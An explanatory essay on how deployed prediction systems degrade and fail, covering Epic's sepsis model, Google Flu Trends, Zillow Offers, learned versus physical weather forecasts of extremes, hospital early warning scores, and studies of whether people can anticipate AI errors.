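In medicine, the record of outcomes may also depend on the doctors. Researchers often count a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture to look for an infection. If the doctors and the model both miss a patient with sepsis, the patient is recorded as not having it, and the model appears to have been right not to raise an alert. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert look right.

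Bias can also make a model look worse than it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses what happens when clinicians respond to a prediction and prevent the outcome. Suppose 80 of the alarm's 170 alerts correctly flag patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 40 of them. Because the treatment worked, only 40 of the 170 alerts appear correct in the record, or 24% instead of 47%.

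A model that passes its tests before deployment still needs to be checked afterwards. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* calls a validation "a single snapshot in time" and proposes scoring each prediction as its outcome becomes known. But Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) write in *From Algorithm to Bedside* that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, though they give no count.

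### A sepsis alarm in the first weeks of COVID-19

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records at many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Epic recommended an alert at a score of 6.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted how many patients each day would have triggered an alert at that threshold. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) would have done so. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) would have.

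Part of this rise came from a 35% fall in the number of patients after hospitals cancelled planned operations. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 would have made up only 14% of those who remained. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day, an increase of 43%.

Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The number of alerts had risen when the nurses said it had.

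It is less clear that the alerts had become less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), calls them spurious and says dataset shift caused them by fundamentally altering the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of the letter's authors was close to the decision, having chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off. But Wong and Cao's study, which shares an author with the letter, did not measure accuracy. It also notes that the remaining patients were sicker. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the additional alerts may have been for patients in real danger.

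Since the model's score depends only on its inputs, the jump in alerts proves that P(X) had changed, but it doesn't show whether P(Y|X) had changed as well. The hospital still had good reason to act, because even accurate alerts take up nurses' time, and its procedures for responding to them assumed a bacterial infection.

### How good was the alarm before the pandemic?

Epic's sepsis model performed poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022).

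The *External Validation* study also found that the model triggered an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). By those figures, only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

The two AUC figures partly measure different things. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input may have raised the score without giving the doctor any new information, much as surgeons' ink marks helped the skin-cancer model.

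Nurses noticed the excess alerts within a month because they could see alerts for patients who looked well. The missed cases produced no alert for anyone on the ward to notice. They became public knowledge only in June 2021, about three years after the model's release, when researchers compared its scores with patients' records.

The first version stayed in use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that at two Houston emergency departments in 2023, this version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommended, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct by that standard. Over the whole hospital stay, it caught 41.5% of cases, and 31.4% of its alerts were correct. In half of the sepsis cases that triggered an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

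### Version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and let each hospital tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

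| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | False alerts among those without sepsis | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The last two columns show the prevalence effect in real hospitals. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false alerts per healthy patient, but a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A hospital that copied another's threshold could also miss many cases. At Michigan, the threshold of 37 that suited Emory would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases.

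These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. The model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The model was also live during the study, so its alerts may have influenced which patients received the tests and antibiotics that define sepsis. The researchers checked for this and found no significant change in how often sepsis appeared in the records.

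A model's measured performance also depends on how its scores are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the same version in 31,951 hospital stays in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The first figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay, and the second to a nurse deciding whether to respond to the score on the screen now.

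Publishing a model's failure doesn't by itself make organisations stop using it. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1, compared with 95 on version 2.

### Google Flu Trends

Sepsis labels are slow and uncertain, whereas the correct answers for Google Flu Trends arrived every week from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2008 Google began using people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. It aimed to predict the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness one or two weeks before the CDC published it.

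According to *Social media*, a review of ways to track outbreaks, Google tested 50 million common searches against CDC data and combined the 45 that matched best. The model was simple. If q is the share of searches that are about flu and v the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, it had the form

ln(v / (1 − v)) = a + b × ln(q / (1 − q)),

where a and b are numbers fitted to past data.

Suppose b is 1 and a frightening news report leads healthy people to search, doubling the number of flu searches. When the shares are small, the formula's estimate of v also roughly doubles, although no more people are ill. This is a change in P(Y|X), because the same volume of searches now goes with fewer visits to the doctor.

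*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes how the model failed twice in five years. In 2009 it did not detect the first wave of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. Google refitted it that September using data from the start of the pandemic, and it tracked the second wave better. Then, in the winter of 2012–13, it greatly overestimated flu levels and put the peak three weeks late. Lazer, a political scientist, wrote that it overshot the peak by 130% and had been overshooting by wide margins for three years.

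In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues argue that the large errors were mostly avoidable. One of the two causes they name is "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge collection of data can replace traditional measurement instead of adding to it. With 50 million candidate searches, some will match past flu seasons by luck. If each irrelevant search has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the record very well, about 50 will. Others will match only because they also peak in winter, so they would not help detect a spring outbreak such as the first wave of H1N1.

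They call the second cause "algorithm dynamics". Google kept changing its search engine, and people kept changing how they used it, so the number of flu searches could rise for reasons unrelated to flu. The review of outbreak tracking suggests that heavy news coverage of flu, and the difficulty of telling flu searches from searches about similar illnesses, may also have raised the count. Because all of these would push up the same numbers, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

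The errors were fairly easy to correct. If the model had estimated 8% for a recent week and the CDC then reported 4%, someone could have halved the next estimate. Lazer and colleagues found that combining the searches with the CDC's slightly older figures, and refitting the model as new data arrived, gave substantially better results than either source alone. Google did refit the model after each of its two public failures, but it didn't correct the overestimates in between. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, the journal *Nature* reported in February 2013 that the estimates were more than double the CDC's. Google stopped publishing them in 2015. Late labels can't explain this failure, because the correct figures were available to anyone within two weeks, but someone still had to compare them with the estimates and act on the difference.

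### Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, had to wait longer to learn whether its forecasts were right. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold houses, so it needed to forecast each house's sale price several months ahead. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for a single quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated.

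A delay in discovering a mistake multiplies its cost. Suppose a company buys 2,000 houses a month and takes four months to sell each one. By the time it learns from the first sale that its forecasts are too high, it owns about 8,000 houses bought on the same forecasts. Rising prices can postpone the discovery further, since a house bought for too much may still sell at a profit.

How much of the loss the model caused is disputed. A few weeks before the closure, Zillow had paused new purchases and blamed a shortage of workers and a backlog of renovations, which would have delayed sales even if the forecasts were accurate. Press reports also described managers raising offers to win more houses. Rival companies kept buying in the same market, so a change in prices alone doesn't fully explain the loss. To separate the causes, an investigator would need the forecast, the offer and the final price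 of each house. Without those figures, the Zillow case is good evidence that a business can risk too much money on forecasts, but weaker evidence of how this model failed.

### How often do models decay?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how common decay is, which can't be inferred from famous failures. They used 32 datasets spanning several years, covering weather, airline delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They trained four standard kinds of model on each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest, a set of boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They excluded data with gaps or abrupt jumps in the quantity to be predicted.

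For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then calculated

relative error = (mean squared error at t₀ + dT) / (mean squared error at t₀),

which is 1 if the model is as good as when it was new and 2 if its squared error has doubled. They report that 91% of the combinations showed degradation.

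Some models got worse slowly, while others worked well for a year and then deteriorated abruptly. In some, the typical error stayed low while the worst errors grew, so a manager who tracked only the typical error would have missed the problem. Two models could also perform differently over time on the same data. On one set of weather records, the neural network broke down after a year of accurate predictions, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

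The 91% figure may include many models that were still useful, because Vela and colleagues don't say how large a rise in error they counted as degradation. The 32 datasets weren't independent, since 15 covered American airports and 11 covered large American companies' shares. The deployments were simulations with small models, so the result can't be applied directly to a modern image classifier or language model.

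Vela and colleagues also claim that ageing is a separate phenomenon which drifting data can trigger but not fully explain. This is hard to accept as stated, because a fixed model's expected error stays the same as long as P(X, Y) does, so a lasting rise in error means that something in the data has changed. Their results support the more modest conclusion that a change too small to notice on a graph can ruin one model and leave another unharmed.

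A study of patient records from a single hospital in Boston suggests how much a medical model's performance can fall over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on patients up to 2019. The AUC for predicting sepsis fell by as much as 0.090. With a drop that large, a doctor with 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, could expect the model to miss one more of the 11 than it would have when new. Performance fell less on the other three tasks, which included predicting deaths. They also tried several training methods meant to find patterns that hold in every period, but none did reliably better than ordinary training on the same years.

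*AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the news site STAT, used the same records to build imitations of commercial sepsis models. Over a decade, the AUC of one imitation, a neural network with the inputs that Epic used, fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to guessing. This was the worst result among several models, some of which held up, and Epic's first version was a simpler kind of model. But the drop was more than twice as large as the one Guo and colleagues found at the same hospital over the same decade, so a model's age is a poor guide to how far it has decayed.

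### Fixed rules go stale too

A written rule cannot detect that the world has changed either. The Patriot's software was designed to run for a few hours at a time, and that design stayed the same when the army began to run the system for days. Before learned models, hospitals used sepsis alarms based on simple criteria such as fever, a fast heartbeat and fast breathing. Many COVID-19 patients have all three, so a rule-based alarm would very probably have gone off more often in April 2020 as well.

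The advantage of the rule is that a doctor can read it. A doctor who knows that an alarm responds to fever can predict, before the first patient arrives, that an epidemic of fever will set it off. The first version of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up the readings with a fixed weight for each, and a doctor with the list of weights could also have made much the same prediction. The formula was proprietary, so in this case commercial secrecy was as much of an obstacle as machine learning. Version 2 combines many decision trees and would be far harder to read, even for someone who had the code.

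Learned models also tend to depend on more inputs, and each can change for a different reason. Finlayson and colleagues list examples from hospitals. A laboratory adopts a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, so a detectable result no longer means what it did. A new set of diagnosis codes replaces the old one. Insurers begin to pay more for treating sepsis, and doctors record it more often. A routine update to the records software changes the definition of a variable, though no one intended to affect a model.

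They recommend that hospital staff flag each such change and check the models that depend on it. Whoever maintains a fixed rule has to do the same, but only for the three or four readings the rule uses.

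## How do engineered and learned systems fail when they do the same job?

A rocket and a chatbot may fail differently mainly because they do different jobs, rather than because one was engineered and the other learned. A fairer comparison gives both kinds of system the same inputs and checks them against the same outcomes. Weather forecasting is the best case for this, because both kinds of system predict the same quantities for the same places, and forecasters can check the predictions within days.

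### Two ways to forecast the weather

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how the pressure, temperature, wind and humidity in each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. The best-known model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution version, HRES, uses boxes about 9 km across.

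A learned weather model uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its developers train the network on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physical model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that one such model, GraphCast, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy.

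Unprecedented weather is a harder test. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the wind circling a tropical cyclone roughly obeys

G = V²/r + fV,

where G is the force of the pressure difference on each kilogram of air, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, and f a number that depends on the Earth's rotation. Take r as 50 km and f as 0.00005 per second. A wind of 20 metres a second then goes with a G of 0.009, and a wind of 40 with 0.034. Suppose someone who has seen only storms in this range draws a straight line between the two points. Within the range, the line is never wrong by more than 1.6 metres a second. But for a storm with a G of 0.1015, it gives a wind of 94. Copying the most similar past storm would give 40. The equation gives 70, because it describes how air moves under a force, and that relation is the same in a stronger storm.

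Numerical models also contain fitted parts. A thundercloud can be smaller than a 9 km box, so the model can't calculate how air moves inside the cloud. Developers add formulas that estimate the average effect of such clouds from conditions in the whole box, and they tune these formulas to observations. Messori and colleagues warn that formulas that work well in most conditions may do worse in extreme ones.

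### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a learned model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. ("Gray swans" are events that are physically possible but absent from the record.) They trained FourCastNet, an early learned model, on ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and on four reduced versions of it:

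- One left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data.
- One left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms.
- Two left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic.

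The researchers trained five copies on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms reached Category 5, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none reached 980 hPa. Category 5 in ERA5 means a pressure below 970 hPa. When the researchers started a forecast after a storm's pressure had fallen below the 988 hPa limit, these models predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in their training data.

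A forecaster would not have noticed the problem from the usual scores, because the models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

The models trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better. They predicted that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms they matched the model trained on the full data. Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but including them in the training data didn't help, because different physical processes drive them. What FourCastNet could forecast therefore depended more on the kind of storm than on its location or pressure alone.

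In 2024, GraphCast and ECMWF's own learned model forecast extreme rain in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. According to Messori and colleagues, researchers attribute this success to similar events elsewhere in the world. An overseer who looked only at Dubai's records would have misjudged where the models could be relied on.

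Even with the full training data, FourCastNet's forecasts violated the wind equation within about 200 km of a storm's centre, but they still predicted Category 5 storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the failures came mainly from a lack of strong storms in the training data, so enforcing the equation might not fix them. They tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, because training 25 copies was expensive.

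### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They used real record-breaking weather instead of creating a gap in the data. They counted a record whenever a place on land exceeded its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, with one event often counting at many neighbouring places.

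Over the whole year, the learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES. On record-breaking events alone, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), especially the shorter ones. The results for 2018 were similar.

The learned models also consistently forecast temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near each place's past extreme. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

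### Is an average forecast a fair opponent?

Critics replied in 2026 that this comparison is based on a misunderstanding of the learned models' output. Developers usually train such models to minimise the squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a town's record is 40 °C, and on each of ten days there is a 30% chance of 42 °C and a 70% chance of 36 °C. A perfect model of this type would predict the average, 37.8 °C, every day, although the temperature would break the record on about three days. A physical simulation run once for each day would also show 42 °C on about three days, though not necessarily the right ones.

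Averaging can therefore explain why the learned models predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors when records occurred. If HRES had no better information than the learned models, its forecasts for the record days would also average 37.8 °C, and its errors would vary more. HRES must have either had better information about those days or tended to forecast higher temperatures in such weather.

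*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, based on the weather that had followed that model's lower and higher forecasts. After that, GraphCast and Fuxi were more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. In the terms used earlier for confidence scores, the learned models could rank hot days well even if the temperatures they forecast were too low. But Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion to the same year's outcomes, which a working forecaster would not have. Zhang and colleagues had also tried shifting the forecasts up and down to trade missed records against false alarms, and HRES still did better in their test.

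In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible outcomes. They compared ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble with two newer learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. The learned ensembles estimated the probability of record heat better than the physical one at every lead time tested.

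ECMWF's physical ensemble was more overconfident about heat records than the learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physical ensemble's past errors, reduced its share to 9–16%. However, the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its probabilities were still worse than those of the learned ensembles.

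The ranking also depends on which data are treated as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The learned ensembles clearly outperformed the physical ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the operational analyses, but not consistently when they used ERA5. The learned ensembles also did better on readings from 5,778 weather stations, where they missed 50–52% of records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

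GraphCast and its contemporaries underestimated records, but the newer result shows that a learned system with a different design need not do so, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues studied one year and one variable, and they don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Temperature varies smoothly, so their result may not apply to storms or rain. For storms, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic learned models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than globally, but the range of intensities they forecast stayed close to that in ERA5.

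### Different mistakes about the same weather

An error rate hides what a forecast got wrong. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published comparisons and found that learned models tend to do well on where and when an event happens, while physical models tend to do better on its peak strength. Four of their cases illustrate this:

| Weather | Physical models | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Cold front, US High Plains, December 2022 | Moved the front too slowly, but the most detailed ones gave it a sharp edge | Better time and place, but no sharp edge |
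| Rainfall in Henan, China, July 2021 | HRES was closer on total rainfall | GraphCast was better on place and timing, but its total was too low |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | Good track, without underestimating the winds | Equally good track, but winds too weak |
| Bands of fast wind over the South China Sea | Too strong and too large | Too weak and too small |

The researchers who studied the cold front suspect that the learned models got its timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move. The same reliance on typical behavior may have kept them from reproducing this front's unusual temperature drop of 13.8 °C in ten seconds.

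These differences matter to a forecaster choosing a second model to check the first. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned models tended to make errors on the same record events, perhaps because they shared training data. One learned model is therefore a weaker check on another than it seems, as was the case with Knight and Leveson's programs. A physical model and a learned one may err in opposite directions, as they did over the South China Sea, in which case averaging them cancels part of the error. Messori and colleagues report that hybrid systems, which combine physical models with machine learning, give some of the largest and most consistent improvements.

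### A points chart against learned hospital scores

Hospitals use early warning scores to identify patients who are about to get much worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a published chart that gives points for vital signs such as breathing rate and pulse, with more points for readings further from normal. A nurse can add up the points without a computer.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 patient stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. In 16,693 of these stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The table shows five of the scores. The alert threshold for each one was set to give about the same false-alarm rate per reading as a NEWS score of 7.

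| Score | Type | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 | 46,682 | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 51,491 | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Learned | 0.828 | 29,036 | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned | 0.808 | 37,996 | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS, an older chart | Points | 0.757 | 60,547 | 64.9% | 5 hours |

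A learned score did best, but NEWS, the simple chart, did at least as well as the other two learned scores. At a lower threshold, the index from Epic, the company behind the sepsis alarm, alerted staff to 6,170 more patients than NEWS and caught 370 fewer deteriorations. The warning times partly reflect the catch rates, because the researchers counted each missed patient as zero hours of warning. The Rothman Index missed more than half of the patients, so its median warning time was zero.

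Edelson and Churpek also helped develop eCART, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), and one author is affiliated with AgileMD, the company that sells it. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence for eCART's lead. More accurate warnings may still not help patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* cites a review that found only one trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without such a score. That trial found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care.

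At the lower threshold, eCART missed 2,704 deteriorations and NEWS missed 2,638, but the published totals don't show whether the scores missed the same patients. The two groups could be nearly identical, made up of patients whose decline was hard for any score to detect. If they were entirely different, a hospital using both scores would have caught everyone.

A nurse can tell from the NEWS chart that it will miss patients whose vital signs stay close to normal until shortly before a collapse. Nurses can't work out what kind of patient Epic's index will miss because, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Epic has not published the index's structure or parameters.

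### The missing measurement

These comparisons measure how often and how badly each system failed, but not whether forecasters or nurses could predict the failures. The errors of Zhang and colleagues' learned models, for example, grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record, but a forecaster learns that margin only when the weather arrives.

HRES has been improved for decades, and most learned weather models still depend on physical models for their training data and starting conditions. Even if one system clearly outperformed the other, the comparison would therefore not isolate the effect of writing rules rather than fitting them to data.

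To directly compare how predictable the two systems' failures are, researchers could give the same overseers the documentation and past results of both systems, then ask them which new cases each would get wrong. They could score those predictions as they now score the forecasts. With weather models, they could check the predictions within two weeks.

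## Can people foresee where a learned system will fail?

Researchers have tested parts of this question. Some asked people to predict when a machine would be right, some measured how much people chose to use it, and some checked whether people noticed its errors. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a driver who never uses cruise control will never be caught out by it, but may have no idea when it would fail. The experiments also rarely compare different kinds of failure. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect the people who work with the system.

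### Learning when Marvin is wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play a game. Objects moved along a production line, and a computer adviser called Marvin judged whether each was defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's judgement gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. The worker could also press a button that computed the correct answer and earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

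4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.8.

The workers couldn't judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random. To earn money, the workers had to learn when Marvin was wrong.

In the simplest games, a single rule determined every error. For example, Marvin might be wrong about all small circles and right about everything else. One worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first half of the game. After one more mistake, on a small red circle, she worked out that colour didn't matter and made the best choice every time from then on.

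The researchers tried many versions of the game, with 25 workers on each. Workers earned less when Marvin made two kinds of error (on red squares and small circles, say) instead of one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features. But workers scored higher when the rule for the errors had more conditions, such as "small red circles" instead of "circles", so the shortest description of the errors wasn't always the most useful.

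Randomness in Marvin's errors hindered workers more. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never about the others, workers still improved steadily. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, they hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action even late in the game. The payoffs may explain part of this. For objects outside the rule, accepting Marvin's judgement in the second case earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so a worker who pressed the button instead lost very little. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes the learning look easier than it was.

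Marvin's errors were simulated, so the results should apply to any system whose errors follow the same pattern, whether engineers wrote it or trained it. The tank controller is like the simplest version of Marvin, since it fails when there is foam on the water. The street-camera classifier is like the last version, but its pattern is much weaker, since it misclassifies 10% of night photographs and 1% of daytime ones. Its overseer also has a harder job than the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study, who learned after every round whether they had chosen well.

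### What one answer suggests about the next

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people see a few answers and guess how well it will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tests, which ranged from mathematics and law to logic puzzles.

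Most people did not change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so the researchers used a program to find pairs more likely to change people's minds. They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when an estimate would change. It did so with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method based only on whether the first answer was right. People's guesses therefore follow consistent patterns. For example, BERT predicted that people would revise their estimate for 46% of random pairs if the first answer was wrong, but only 32% if it was right.

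Vafa and colleagues show how people's habits of generalizing from what they see a model do, even when consistent, could make a better model worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the first fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of its answers will be wrong.

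To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored each of eight models by how well people's expectations matched its answers. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the chance of success that a person would give it. The score for one question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

where α is the weight on wrong answers. They averaged this over 500 pairs of questions and divided by the highest possible average. An α of 1 suits a person who will use a model if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 suits one who insists on 99%.

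| Model | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when α was 1 and the worst when α was 99. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that a more capable model may therefore do worse when mistakes have serious consequences.

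The scores don't support quite so strong a conclusion. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and because of the division, a model gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The score is then roughly the average doubt, 1 − b, about the questions the model got wrong. People would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they each got wrong, with GPT-4 a point or two higher. That is a small difference for 500 pairs, and the values of b came from the BERT model of people's beliefs, not from people using GPT-4.

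The figures suggest that people could barely tell which questions any of the models would get wrong. GPT-4's lead when α is 1 doesn't show that people understood it better. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly, without reading it, would score 0.57 with a model that was right 80% of the time and 0.46 with one that was right 35% of the time.

In one example from the survey, Llama-2 correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several players had swapped places. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical problem with the positions changed, but it got that one wrong.

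*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game in which players state how likely they think GPT-4 is to succeed at various questions. The game scores each prediction by log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the player gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. According to a public results page, one player was "highly over-confident" and would have scored better by being less certain.

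The penalty for overconfidence is severe. Imagine a player who is right about 60% of the questions. If the player always states 90% confidence, the average loss is

−0.6 × ln(0.9) − 0.4 × ln(0.1) ≈ 0.98.

Stating 60% would reduce the score to 0.67. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.69, much better than the confident player. But one player's result doesn't show how well people do in general, and even an average over all players would describe only those who chose to visit the site. The game also concerns GPT-4 as it was at launch in 2023, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently.

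### One ability or several?

People may misjudge an AI partly because they expect it to be equally good at everything. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 participants 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and another player had each answered correctly. The other player was a person for half of the participants and an AI for the other half. The researchers chose language models whose scores on each topic were close to those of the human players, so that any difference in the estimates would come from participants' beliefs about AI.

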